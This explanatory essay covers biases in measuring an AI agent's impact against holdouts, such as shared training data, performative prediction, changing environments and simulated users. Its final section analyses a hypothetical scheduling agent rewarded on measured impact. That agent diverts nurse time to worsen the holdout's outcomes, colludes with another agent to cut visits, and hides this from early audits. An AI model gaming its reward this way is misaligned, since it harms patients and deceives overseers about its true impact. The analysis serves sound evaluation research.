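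The method accurately recovered the true effect on a simulated platform where language models played both the humans and the AI agents, but real people may interact in ways that the equation leaves out. The probabilities also have to be right on average. If the groups labelled 80% and 40% human are really 60% and 30% human, their direct effects are 1.2 and 0.6, and the same line gives 1.5 instead of 2. An operator who fits the equation to a few months of data has to assume that people and software will keep affecting each other in the same way for the two years until the outcome arrives.

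## When the comparison system learns from the agent's data

Even a holdout with its own nurses can stop being a fair baseline if the system that serves it learns from the agent's data. Suppose a health service compares its new agent with the old scheduler, and both systems retrain every month on all patients' records. The old scheduler then learns what the agent has discovered. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Cong and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias, because each system's performance depends partly on data its competitor produced.

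### How shared records change the holdout

1. The agent tries calling patients in the evening, which the old scheduler rarely does.
2. The records of those calls go into the shared pool. They show that many more patients answer in the evening.
3. The old scheduler retrains on the pool and starts to call in the evening too.
4. Admissions fall in the holdout, which no longer shows how patients would have done under the old scheduler alone.

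The assignment list hasn't changed, but holdout patients get a different treatment in month 12 than in month 1. This violates the part of SUTVA that allows only one version of each treatment.

Suppose 100 patients would have 19 admissions with the old scheduler everywhere and 17 with the agent everywhere. Half of that difference, 1 admission, comes from training on the agent's evening calls. In a trial with equal groups, half of the pooled training data comes from the agent, so each group gets half of this benefit, or 0.5 fewer admissions. The holdout then has 18.5 admissions and the agent's group has 17.5, so the measured impact is 1 admission instead of 2.

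An analyst would have trouble noticing the error. The figures are 19 and 18 before any retraining, and admissions then drift down by 0.5 in both groups, so the gap stays at 1. The shared decline looks like an outside trend, such as a better drug.

Brennan and colleagues derive the bias from a model in which users' records affect one another's recommendations. If each system's records are equally useful to both systems, it simplifies to:

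bias = γ₀ − γ₁

Here γ₀ is the benefit of training on a pool entirely from the old system, and γ₁ is the benefit of training on a pool entirely from the new one. In the example, the bias is 0 − 1 = −1. The bias is positive when the old system produces more useful data. For instance, an agent that always calls at the same hour may do well in a trial because it trains on the old scheduler's more varied calls, then do worse after replacing it.

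The contaminated baseline of 18.5 may be closer to the right one for deciding whether to renew the agent. If the service switches the agent off after the trial, the old scheduler keeps what it has learned, so admissions may stay near 18.5 for a while. The right baseline for measuring what the agent has achieved is still 19.

Brennan and colleagues also simulated 100 users choosing from a catalogue that grew to 1,000 items. Sharing data biased most of the comparisons between recommendation algorithms. In the worst cases, the estimated rate at which users took up items was almost ten times the true rate. Often only one of the two algorithms benefited from the shared data. For example, an algorithm that recommends items at random doesn't learn from data, but its recommendations produce valuable data for a competitor that does.

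### Recent content on a global recommender

The field evidence comes from a recommendation system with millions of users. The platform boosted recently published content in countries that made up 25% of the experiment. The other countries kept the existing algorithm, but data from both groups went into the same training pool. Brennan and colleagues found that users in the comparison countries watched more new content if their country's viewing had overlapped heavily with viewing in the treated countries before the experiment. Their explanation is that treated users generated data on which new items people liked, and the existing algorithm then recommended those items to similar users elsewhere.

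If the platform had randomised individual users, sharing between friends could have been a simpler explanation. A treated user could have sent a new video to a friend in the comparison group, who would then have watched more recent content without any help from the algorithm. Assigning whole countries puts most friends in the same group, but the training pool still combines data across countries.

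Assigning treatment by country doesn't rule out social contact completely. People in countries that watch the same videos often share a language and are more likely to have friends in each other's countries. In the treated countries, however, overlap with other treated countries made almost no difference, which favours the training-data explanation. Messages from friends abroad would probably have had some effect there too, though users who already see a lot of new content may have little room to watch more. Brennan and colleagues compared countries before and during the experiment, and acknowledge that their evidence is not fully rigorous.

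When the new system has only a small share of users, most of its training data comes from the system it is meant to replace. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* reports a redesign of thumbnail images that showed no significant effect in tests before either of two launches but a positive effect after both. Changes to ranking algorithms also did better after launch than in their tests. Training data may not be the main reason for the thumbnail result, because creators also updated their thumbnails to suit the new format, and the paper gives no effect sizes that would help separate the two causes.

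### How shared data can pick the wrong winner

An error in the size of an effect may not matter to an operator who only wants to know which system is better. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, studied when the comparison gets even that wrong. They used the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial and error. A system repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the result of the option it picked. Its regret after T decisions is the reward it missed by not always choosing the best option:

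regret = T × (average reward of the best option) − (total reward received)

A greedy algorithm tries each option once and then always picks the one with the best average so far. Suppose patients answer 80% of evening calls and 20% of morning calls. There is a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance that a greedy scheduler's first evening call goes unanswered and its first morning call is answered. The evening average is then zero and the morning average can never fall to zero, so the scheduler calls in the morning forever. Each morning call loses 0.6 answers on average, so the expected regret averages at least 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024 answers per call, and the total grows in proportion to the number of calls.

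An exploring scheduler avoids this problem by sometimes choosing a time at random. Suppose it does so with probability 10/t on its t-th call (and always on the first ten). Half of its random calls are in the morning, but random calls become rarer, so its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of calls.

| Calls per scheduler | Regret of greedy scheduler alone | Regret of exploring scheduler | Regret of greedy scheduler with shared records |
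|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | at least 24 | about 17 | a few |
| 10,000 | at least 240 | about 24 | a few |
| 100,000 | at least 2,400 | about 30 | a few |

When the two share records, the greedy scheduler soon corrects its mistake using data from the exploring scheduler's random evening calls. Only the exploring scheduler loses answered calls to collect that data, so after 100,000 calls each, the greedy scheduler is ahead by almost 30 answered calls in the trial. If each had worked alone, the greedy scheduler would have been behind by at least 2,370.

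Li and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm's regret grows in proportion to T when it runs alone, but stays below a constant when it shares data with any algorithm that picks the best option often enough. If the other algorithm explores at the ideal rate, the measured gap in regret is of order log T and favors the greedy algorithm, while the true gap is of order T and favors the other algorithm.

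The sign stays correct when the worse algorithm explores too much. A scheduler that always picks a random time for 10% of its calls loses about 3,000 answers in 100,000 calls, whether or not it shares records, because it keeps making random calls however much data it has. Li and colleagues prove that the sign is correct for two families of algorithms whose members differ in how much they explore. In their simulations of one family, a single trial with shared data was more reliable than separate runs at identifying the better algorithm, probably because both algorithms had the same good or bad luck. Sharing made the comparison less reliable when the algorithms differed in how wrong their initial beliefs were, since the shared data quickly corrected the worse beliefs.

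The model assumes that all users respond alike and that their responses don't change over time. Sharing data would matter less for a scheduler that learned each patient's habits separately, because it would gain little from other patients' records. The model also assumes that results arrive before the next decision. Hospital admissions are too slow to guide monthly retraining, so the schedulers would have to learn from quick signals such as answered calls. In a two-year trial, they could be retrained on those signals 24 times before the service has its final count of admissions.

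### Giving the apparent winner more traffic

Operators rarely know in advance whether an algorithm explores too little. Li and colleagues propose a check that uses the gradual increase in traffic, or ramp-up, with which many companies launch a new system. If the new system really is better, giving it more users should improve the average outcome over everyone. The check raises a warning when the opposite happens:

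new system looks better in an equal split, but Ȳ(p′) < Ȳ(p) for some p′ > p

Here Ȳ(p) is the average outcome across both groups when the new system serves a share p of users, and higher values are better.

They simulated this with a greedy algorithm as the new system and an exploring algorithm as the old one. The greedy algorithm looked better at every share of traffic, but total regret rose sharply once its share reached about 96%, which left the exploring algorithm only about eight of the 200 decisions in each run. When both algorithms explored enough, overall performance improved steadily as the better one got more traffic, and the check correctly gave no warning.

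A warning at 96% is a practical problem because an operator who has moved that much traffic has nearly finished the launch. In larger trials, the warning could come even later. If the greedy scheduler makes 99% of 100,000 calls, the exploring one still makes 1,000, about 56 of them at random times. That is enough to correct a greedy scheduler that started badly, so overall performance would fall only when the service removed the last 1%. The service could keep that 1%. The trial's result was correct for a mixture of the two systems, so it would be a mistake to launch the greedy one alone.

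The check also takes too long for a slow outcome if the service raises the share in steps, with two years at each step. A bad flu season could raise admissions between steps, which would set off a false alarm. The service could instead give different regions different shares at the same time, as the French job-counselling trial did. Each region would need its own training pool, and the service would need enough regions to average out their other differences.

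### Keeping the training data apart

A data-diverted experiment, in which each system trains only on records from its own group, removes only part of the error. In the example with equal groups, the old scheduler never learns about evening calls, so the holdout stays at 19 admissions. But the agent has only half as many of its own records as it would after launch, so its group has 17.5 admissions instead of 17. The measured impact is 1.5, closer to the true 2. With 5% of patients in the agent's group, the measured impact would be 1.05, hardly better than with shared data.

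Separate data can also make chance differences look like real effects. Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, simulated a video platform that recommends long or short videos according to predicted viewing time and the predicted chance that a user watches to the end. The two versions under test differed slightly in how much weight they gave to finishing. Si ran 100 trials of 1.28 million users each and compared four ways of training. These are the results for one outcome, the share of short videos that the platform recommended:

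| Training data | Average error in the estimated effect | Standard deviation across trials | False positives with identical versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.018 | 0.002 | 4% |
| None (both systems frozen) | 0.011 | 0.001 | 6% |
| Separate | −0.003 | 0.015 | 94% |
| Shared but weighted | 0.002 | 0.004 | 45% |

The false positive rate should be about 5%, but with separate data it was 65% for viewing time and 60% for finishing rates. All users in a group get their recommendations from the same model, so chance variation in that model's training affects the whole group. The usual standard error, which treats users as independent, was 0.001, but the true variation was 15 times as large. A health service that separated its training data could therefore find a "significant" difference between two copies of the same agent. Training several independent copies for each group would reveal this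 variation, but each copy would have even less data.

Small groups increase the error from separating the data. When only 20% of users had the new version, the average error with separate data was −0.019, about as large as the error from sharing (0.017). The platform can at least balance the comparison by using two equally small groups and excluding all other users from the analysis.

Freezing both systems at the start prevents them from learning from each other, but both then go out of date, and the trial leaves out everything they would have learned on their own. Over two years, that learning could account for most of the difference between them.

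### Weighting or filtering the shared records

Si's own remedy keeps the shared pool but changes how much each record counts. A separate model estimates the probability that a record with given features came from each group. When the old scheduler retrains, each record gets the weight:

weight = (probability that the record came from the old scheduler's group) / (share of patients in that group)

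Suppose the two groups are the same size, and the agent makes 80% of its calls in the evening while the old scheduler makes 20% of its calls then. An evening call in the pool has a 20% chance of being the old scheduler's, so its weight is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. A morning call gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. Evening calls make up half of the pool before weighting and 20% after, which matches their share in the old scheduler's records.

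Weighting needs an extra model and separate training for each group. It also left a false-positive rate of 45% for the share of short videos, compared with 9% for viewing time and 11% for finishing. Weighting doesn't always prevent one algorithm from benefiting from the other's exploration, although Brennan and colleagues say it does. If a scheduler keeps a separate success rate for each time of day, all evening calls have the same weight, so the weights cancel when it calculates the evening average. The greedy scheduler in the earlier example would still learn, without exploring, that evening calls work. Si's method helped in the simulation because the models there were too simple to fit long and short videos equally well, so the mix of videos in the training data affected their predictions.

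Filtering the pool would stop the greedy scheduler from learning this way. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that choose online ads and bid for the space to show them. Its method runs each of the old system's records through the new system, and trains the new system on a record only if the two would have made similar choices. For the clinics, this filter would remove the agent's evening calls from the old scheduler's training data whenever the old scheduler would have called in the morning.

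In the simulation, the best filter kept about 22% of the other system's records. It produced ad choices closer to those of a system that had never shared data than full sharing or full separation did. The distance from those choices was 0.51 with the filter, 0.80 with separate data and 6.61 with shared data, where zero is a perfect match.

Their live test compared the methods over three days for a single advertiser. The reference system, which had trained only on its own data, paid 19.58 per click in local currency. The two filtered systems paid 20.02 and 24.94, compared with 9.73 for shared data and 10.74 for separate data. But the reference system's 95% interval ran from 13.33 to 32.16 and overlapped all the others, so the test doesn't show which method is best.

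### Dividing users or content

Clustered assignment, as in the country experiment, works if systems learn mainly from users in the same cluster. In Brennan and colleagues' simulations, it removed less bias than separating the data and gave less precise estimates, but it avoided the new bias that separation caused by leaving the systems with less training data. It suits video recommendations because data on Brazilian videos matter little to viewers in Japan. The clinics are different because "patients answer in the evening" may be true in every region. A single model trained on all regions' records would apply that lesson to the holdout, however carefully the service drew its clusters.

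A platform can also divide both its users and its content at random, so that each group of users sees only its own share of items. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) calls this a user-corpus co-diverted experiment. For example, 5% of users see only 5% of the content, which keeps the number of users per item the same as at full launch. Data on a new video come only from the group that can see it.

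This design removed the most bias in the main set of simulations by Brennan and colleagues. But it leaves each system with fewer records and fewer items to choose from, and if one depends more on a large catalogue, the trial will make it look worse than it is. Snap's researchers found a substantial loss of viewing time when they isolated parts of a platform in a similar way. The design also works less well for general lessons than for lessons about particular items. For example, a health service can divide its nurses between two groups, but a lesson about evening calls would still apply to all of them.

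### Agents that share a memory

Agents built on language models could contaminate a holdout without retraining if all versions share a store of notes. If the new version writes "patients who work rarely answer before 6 p.m.", the old version could act on the note the same afternoon. Li and colleagues mention language models only as a possible extension of their work, so an operator can't learn from their theorems how large this error would be or when it would reverse the sign of the estimated impact.

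Notes should be easier to separate than training data. The service could give each version its own copy of the store when the trial starts and block each from reading what the other writes later. As with separate training data, a version with few patients would then build up its notes more slowly than it would after launch. Both versions would still need to read the notes in patients' medical records. If the agent writes there that a patient has been skipping her tablets, hiding the note from the old version could put her at risk when she moves to a holdout clinic.

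## When the agent changes the environment for everyone

If the agent takes nurses from a neighbouring region, the health service can still look for a baseline in a region farther away. After a few years, though, the agent may have affected every region that could serve as a baseline. Suppose family doctors across the country stop phoning their chronically ill patients because an agent now phones most of them. Patients get out of the habit of tracking their own tablets, temporary nurses become more expensive, and colleges stop training people to schedule visits. Even a clinic that has never used the agent then loses much of what kept its patients well.

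Suppose clinics with the agent have 17 admissions per 100 patients and would have had 19 if nobody had ever introduced it. A clinic without the agent today has 21, because doctors no longer phone its patients. A new randomised holdout would also have 21, so the measured impact would be 4 fewer admissions per 100 patients instead of 2, even if the agent took no nurses from the holdout and the two systems shared no data. That is a fair estimate of how much admissions would rise if the service switched the agent off tomorrow, at least until doctors started phoning again. But it overstates what the agent has achieved since it arrived, because half of it comes from patients and doctors now depending on the agent. Similarly, if the developers who refused to work without AI in METR's second trial had also lost some of their unaided skill, a trial that forced them to work without it would have overstated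 what AI had added.

### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions are "performative", meaning that they influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They write D(θ) for the data that arise when people act on a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average error on those data:

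PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all models. A performatively stable model has the lowest error on the data it produced, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged.

A clinic version of the paper's coin-flip example shows the difference. Half the patients are frail, with a 70% chance of admission this year, and half are sturdy, with a 30% chance. A model then gives doctors a risk score for each patient. Doctors admit high-scoring patients more readily, so a frail patient's chance of admission rises by 1 point for every 4 points her score is above 50%, and a sturdy patient's falls by 1 point for every 4 points below 50%.

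A model trained on the old records predicts 70% for frail patients, and 75% of them go into hospital. After retraining it predicts 75%, and the actual figure rises to 76.25%. Further retraining brings both figures to about 76.7%, the stable point. The general formulas, in which θ is the distance of the prediction from 50%, are:

stable: θ = μ / (1 − ε)

optimal: θ = μ / (1 − 2ε)

Here μ is 0.2, the distance from 50% without the model, and ε is 0.25, the strength of the feedback. The optimal model predicts 90% for frail patients, and 80% of them go into hospital. Its predictions are 10 points too high, but its average squared error is lower than the stable model's (0.170 against 0.179) because it makes outcomes easier to predict. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error, so it doesn't imply that frail patients do better.

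The stable model is a poor baseline, even though it would pass any check of its accuracy. It correctly predicts 76.7%, but the figure without the model is 70%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable model as one that nobody can show to be suboptimal using the data that result from its use. Finding the optimal model requires a counterfactual comparison, as *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) points out, because the analyst must know what data a different model would have produced.

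Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex, and if small changes to the model change the data only slightly. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which, without such conditions, retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

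For slow outcomes, the most doubtful assumption is that the same model produces the same data whenever someone deploys it. If patients have stopped tracking their tablets, going back to January's model in December will not restore the habits they had in January.

### Effects before and after people adapt

*Long-term Causal Effects of Interventions in Multiagent Economic Mechanisms* (Toulis and Parkes, 2015) distinguishes a change's immediate effect from its effect once everyone has adapted. Its example is an auction's reserve price, the lowest price the seller will accept. Raising it might increase revenue from $100 to $110 per auction in the first week. If bidders then lower their bids or move to another platform, revenue could fall to $95. A one-week test would miss this eventual loss of $5 per auction.

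They define the long-term effect of rule A compared with rule B as:

effect at time T = (result at T if everyone is under A) − (result at T if everyone is under B)

This is the full-deployment effect at a date T late enough for people to have adapted. A trial puts only some people under each rule and usually ends before T, so the analyst has to extrapolate both from some people to everyone and from the trial period to T.

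Toulis and Parkes do this by assuming that people's actions come from a few underlying behaviours, such as aggressive or cautious bidding. The analyst estimates each behaviour's share at the start and how the shares change under each rule, then projects them forward to T as if everyone were under that rule.

The method needs three assumptions. Before the trial, both groups must have the same expected mix of behaviours. The analyst must know the right form of model for how that mix changes. And given the rule and the past mix of behaviours, knowing who else is under which rule must not improve the prediction of what comes next.

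That last assumption would probably fail in the clinics. A doctor with a tenth of her patients on the agent will keep phoning the others, but she may stop phoning altogether once the agent serves all of them. A 10% trial would not reveal this change, however long it ran. Toulis and Parkes illustrate the method with a laboratory game that 40 people played in two sessions of 60 rounds, a much simpler setting than a health service.

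### The robot that wears out its motor

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three ways an agent's environment can change. Passive non-stationarity is change that has nothing to do with the agent, active non-stationarity is change caused by the agent's own past actions, and hybrid non-stationarity is a combination of the two.

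Their example is a robot that does one task a day. It earns 8 if it walks and 10 if it runs, but running wears out the motor, which lowers the next day's reward for both. Suppose each day of running costs 1% of all later rewards:

| Day | Reward for running, after running every day | Reward for walking that day with the same worn motor | Reward for walking, after walking every day |
|---|---|---|---|
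| 1 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 24 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 8 |
| 101 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 8 |

On any day, running earns 25% more than walking. An analyst who assumes the motor is simply rusting would therefore recommend running every day, and each run would do more damage. By day 48, a robot that had always walked would have earned more in total than one that had always run.

The error comes from the baseline. On day 101, running seems to add about 0.7 compared with walking on the same worn motor, but it loses 4.3 compared with a robot that had never run. A scheduling agent could do similar damage if it phoned patients every day. It might reach more of them this month than a weekly caller, but after a year fewer patients might answer anyone's calls. A new comparison of daily and weekly calls would then start with patients who were already tired of being called.

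### Forecasting with OPEN

Chandak and colleagues developed an algorithm called OPEN to forecast how a policy will perform when its own actions change the environment.

1. For each past period, estimate how the policy of interest would have performed, using the importance weights of ordinary off-policy evaluation.
2. Estimate how that performance changes from one period to the next when the policy itself is in use.
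3. Apply the estimated change repeatedly, starting from the latest period, to forecast future performance.

The second step is needed because the records show how the environment changed under the logging policy. Suppose that under this policy the robot ran on a random 10% of days, so the reward for running fell by only 0.1% a day on average. Extending that trend for 100 days from a new motor gives a forecast reward of 9.0, but if the robot ran every day, the reward would fall to 3.7.

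OPEN corrects this by weighting the changes too:

expected performance next period = average of (ρᵢ × Ĵᵢ₊₁)

Here Ĵᵢ₊₁ is the first step's estimate for the next period, and ρᵢ is the importance weight for the actions in period i. The average is over periods with the same current performance. For a policy that always runs, ρᵢ is 10 after a day of running and zero after a day of walking, so only the 1% losses count and the forecast is 3.7.

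The estimates from the first step are noisy. If each period's performance were regressed directly on the previous period's, noise in the predictor would pull the estimated coefficient towards zero. Chandak and colleagues therefore first predict each period's estimate from the one before it, then use these smoothed values in the main regression.

OPEN allows performance to change but assumes that the way it changes stays fixed. It also assumes that past performance contains enough information to predict the next change under any given policy. The paper gives the example of a motor that violates this second assumption because it deteriorates without any visible effect until it breaks. The clinics could have the same problem if overworked nurses kept every appointment for two years and then quit within a few months of each other, since nothing in the admissions records would predict the resignations.

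Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN on the toy robot and three other simulated tasks, running 30 trials at each speed of change. The other tasks involved a car that lost more power the faster the agent drove it, a diabetes patient whose body changed only for reasons unrelated to the agent's actions, and air ambulances that wore out with use while the number of emergencies also varied. Ordinary weighted importance sampling worked well when nothing changed, but its bias grew as change got faster. A method designed for passive change did better, and OPEN generally did better still. OPEN outperformed that method even on the diabetes task, where there was no active change to correct for. The researchers attribute this to the other method's sensitivity to its settings, so part of OPEN's advantage may come from better forecasting in general.

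When the environment changed quickly, OPEN's estimates sometimes varied so much that its total error rose. OPEN also gives no confidence intervals, and the researchers say that using it as is in safety-critical settings "would be irresponsible".

A health service would have far too little data. The researchers' illustration uses 2,000 past periods, which would take more than 160 years to collect at one period a month. OPEN also forecasts what would happen if a policy took over now, in the environment that the agent has already changed. For the clinics, a perfect forecast for the old scheduler would therefore be 21 admissions, the figure for switching the agent off, rather than the 19 that would have occurred if the agent had never been introduced.

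### The 2020 Facebook feed experiment

Operators can also change the environment for a whole comparison group halfway through a trial. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, during the US election. It randomly gave some consenting Facebook users a feed with the newest posts first, while the comparison group kept Facebook's usual ranking algorithm. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and the paper concluded that algorithms may not be the root cause of problems such as rising polarisation.

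In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that the "usual" algorithm had changed. Facebook's owner, Meta, made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes around the election, some of which made untrustworthy news less visible. Using a separate dataset from Meta, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day. They argue that the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of the 40.9%.

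A rough calculation suggests that the measures don't explain the whole difference between the feeds. If the chronological feed had 100 units of untrustworthy content, the algorithmic feed had about 59. If the measures lowered that figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them, still 22% below the chronological feed. The true correction is probably smaller, because election day came almost six weeks into the experiment. The two papers also define untrustworthy content differently, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

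The 24% also has a baseline problem, because it comes from a before-and-after comparison and the election changed both what people posted and how Facebook ranked it. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the algorithm's effect, which would make the 24% too low.

The timing of the measures also matters, and most of it isn't public. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, describes 12 of the 63 measures, drawing on a leaked congressional memo that he co-wrote. One lowered the ranking of posts containing claims of voter fraud. Facebook switched it off on 30 November, more than three weeks before the experiment ended, and switched it back on after the 6 January attack on the US Capitol. The comparison group may therefore have had at least three versions of the algorithm in three months.

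Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stand by their process and results, and had cautioned that their findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their paper had also acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, because random assignment still makes it a fair comparison between a chronological feed and the algorithm Facebook was using that autumn. But readers wanted to know about the algorithm Facebook normally uses, and the emergency measures make the experiment weaker evidence about that.

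Even if the algorithm had stayed constant, the study would not have shown the full effect of switching everyone to a chronological feed, because publishers kept writing posts for the algorithm that most users still had. If everyone had switched, publishers might have started posting more often to stay near the top. A health service can at least deal with the problem of a changing algorithm by keeping the holdout's scheduler fixed or recording the date of every change to it.

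### Simulated users as a baseline

When no unaffected people remain, an analyst might try to simulate some with a language model. The model can play a patient from a short description and respond both with and without the agent. This costs little, doesn't take nurses away from anyone and doesn't require a two-year wait.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, show that such an experiment may compare different people even when their descriptions are identical. A language model fills in whatever the description leaves out, using the treatment as a clue. In one example, the simulated user is a 30-year-old man with a health-coaching agent. The model may respond as a serious athlete would if the agent talks about exercise in technical terms, and as a less active man would if the agent talks in general terms. The researchers call this user drift.

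In a real randomised trial, both groups have the same mix of hidden traits X for a given description L, written P(X | L). In the simulation, the mix also depends on the treatment A, written P(X | A, L), because the model learned from records in which people's traits affected which treatments they got.

Drift could easily reverse the result for the clinics. Suppose the real patients are again 10 frail ones with one admission a year each and 90 others with 0.1 each, for a total of 19 admissions. Real patients who get frequent nurse calls tend to be sicker, so the model simulates 15 frail patients per 100 when the description includes the agent's calls. Those patients would have 23.5 admissions without help. Even if the simulation correctly subtracts the 2 that the calls prevent, 21.5 remain, and the agent appears to cause 2.5 extra admissions.

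Lin and colleagues check for drift with negative control outcomes, which are facts that the treatment can't change, such as a person's race. They ask simulated users in both conditions about these facts and compare the answers:

drift = ½ × Σ |P(answer with treatment) − P(answer without treatment)|

An analyst could ask the simulated patients whether they were already frail before the agent's first call. If 15% say yes in one condition and 10% in the other, the measure is 0.05, though it should be zero apart from sampling noise.

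The researchers tested six language models on opinion surveys and on conversations about books and films, and found substantial drift in most cases. They suggest that models drift because they can infer a coherent person from context, so more capable models would drift more. The evidence for this is mixed, since the two smallest and oldest models hardly drifted in the film conversations, but one of them drifted the most in the surveys.

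Their remedy is to add more details to each description, such as the user's religion or views on related questions, and keep those details the same in both conditions. This often reduced drift. In the surveys, however, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased drift for several models. Questions closely related to the treatment worked better. In the conversations, one model barely improved. The researchers warn that the method may not remove all of the bias.

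*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) compared simulations with 67 past marketing tests at a large online shop. For each test, Hut and Masoero simulated 1,000 real customers and showed each simulated customer both versions of the advertisement. This made the estimates more precise, but it doesn't prevent drift, because the model can still play a different person each time. The simulation got the direction of the effect right 70% of the time. But its estimated effects were far too large, and it led to the same launch decision as the real test only 41% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

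Hut and Masoero then calibrated the simulation against customers' real behaviour before each of 16 tests, and the squared error fell by a factor of about 77. Most of the real effects were close to zero, so a forecast of no effect for every test would also have had a small squared error, which makes the improvement less impressive. All the tests measured clicks on advertisements, a much faster and simpler outcome than hospital admissions.

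Calibration also needs real records of how people behave without the treatment. The health service has such records from before the launch, when admissions were at 20. It could use them to help simulate patients as they were then, but they don't show how those patients, their doctors and the cost of hiring nurses would have changed over the next two years without the agent.

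## What an agent gains by worsening its own baseline

In the examples so far, the agent has harmed its comparison group by accident. If the operator rewards it for measured impact, it has something to gain from that harm. Suppose the health service scores the agent with this reward:

R(a) = B(a) − Y(a)

Here a is whatever the agent does, Y(a) is admissions per 100 of its own patients, and B(a) is the baseline. The difference in reward between two courses of action, a and a′, is:

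R(a) − R(a′) = [Y(a′) − Y(a)] + [B(a) − B(a′)]

If the agent's actions don't affect the baseline, the second bracket is zero, and the action with the fewest admissions gets the highest reward. This is true even if the baseline is wrong. A baseline fixed at 25 instead of 19 would overstate the agent's impact by 6 for every action, so the agent would have no reason to behave differently. If the agent's actions do affect the baseline, adding one admission to it increases the reward as much as preventing an actual admission.

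### An hour of nurse time

Suppose the agent's group and the holdout are the same size, and the agent can pay for one more hour of nurse time. It could book a nurse with a free hour to visit a patient who needs help, which avoids 1 admission. Or it could book a routine visit from a nurse the holdout clinics rely on, which makes no difference to the agent's own patient but leads to 1.5 extra admissions in the holdout.

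| Use of the hour | Admissions, agent's patients | Admissions, holdout | Change in reward | Admissions in the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better care | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Diversion | 0 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |

Diversion earns 50% more, although it leaves the region with 2.5 more admissions than better care would.

A small holdout further increases the reward for diversion, because each admission there has a larger effect on the average. If the agent serves 9,000 patients and the holdout has 1,000, better care lowers the agent's average by 0.011 per 100 patients, while diversion raises the holdout's by 0.15. Diversion would then improve the agent's measured impact more than better care would, even if it caused only one extra admission for every eight that the same hours could have prevented.

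The agent may still do good work at first. With equal groups, a visit that avoids 3 admissions earns twice as much as diversion, so the agent would make the most urgent visits first. It would gain from switching to diversion only once the best remaining visit avoids fewer than 1.5 admissions. An audit in the first few months could therefore find nothing wrong.

Economists have studied the same problem in pay that depends on how workers perform relative to their colleagues. *Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers* explains that such pay partly protects workers from bad luck that affects everyone, much as subtracting a holdout's admissions removes the effect of a flu season. But it also gives workers a reason to sabotage their colleagues' measured performance, to agree with them to slack off, or to look for jobs among inept colleagues. An agent could do the equivalent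 of each. Diversion sabotages the baseline. Two agents that serve as each other's baseline could both cut back on visits without either losing any reward. And an agent that can influence where it works would gain by choosing a region whose neighbours are getting worse.

### Auctions, teams of agents and training algorithms

Other fields also subtract a baseline from a reward, and they take care that the recipient can't influence it. One example is the Groves mechanism, a payment rule that makes honest bidding the best choice for every bidder in an auction. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a sale of two items. Ann values the first item at 6, Ben values the second at 5, and Cat values only the pair, at 9. (The names are added here.) The auction gives Ann and Ben one item each, for a total value of 11. Without Ann, the best use of the items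 would be to give both to Cat, for a value of 9. Ann therefore pays the 4 by which her presence reduces the value that the others get, from 9 to 5. She keeps 6 − 4 = 2, which is also 11 − 9:

bidder's gain = (total value with the bidder) − (best total value without the bidder)

The 9 depends only on the other bids, so Ann's own bid can increase her gain only by increasing the total. *The uniqueness of dynamic Groves mechanisms on restricted domains* (2020) gives a formula of the same form for players who deal with each other repeatedly. But the guarantee covers only Ann's own bid. If she persuaded Cat to bid 6 instead of 9, Ann would pay 1 instead of 4 without increasing the total. The scheduling agent does the same thing when it makes the holdout worse.

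Researchers who train teams of agents use a similar formula, the difference reward, which is the team's result minus the result the team would have had if one agent had taken some fixed default action. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls its version the "wonderful life" reward and explains that the subtraction removes some of the noise that the other agents create. Garrido-Merchán proves that, if the other agents' actions are held fixed, an agent can improve its difference reward only by also improving the team's result. The proof no longer applies if the schedulers at other clinics respond to the agent's bookings, because the subtracted term then changes too.

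Even when no agent can influence its baseline, the rewards may not add up to the team's result. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, three agents produce 14 together, but their difference rewards are 6, 6 and 3, which total 15. Some of the gains require more than one agent, and the formula counts those gains more than once. A health service with several agents would make the same mistake if it added up their separate impacts.

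Policy-gradient training, a common way to train agents, also subtracts a baseline. The algorithm makes an action more likely if its result was better than b(s), which is usually the result to expect in situation s. The baseline makes learning less noisy without changing its average direction:

Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) b(s) = b(s) ∇Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

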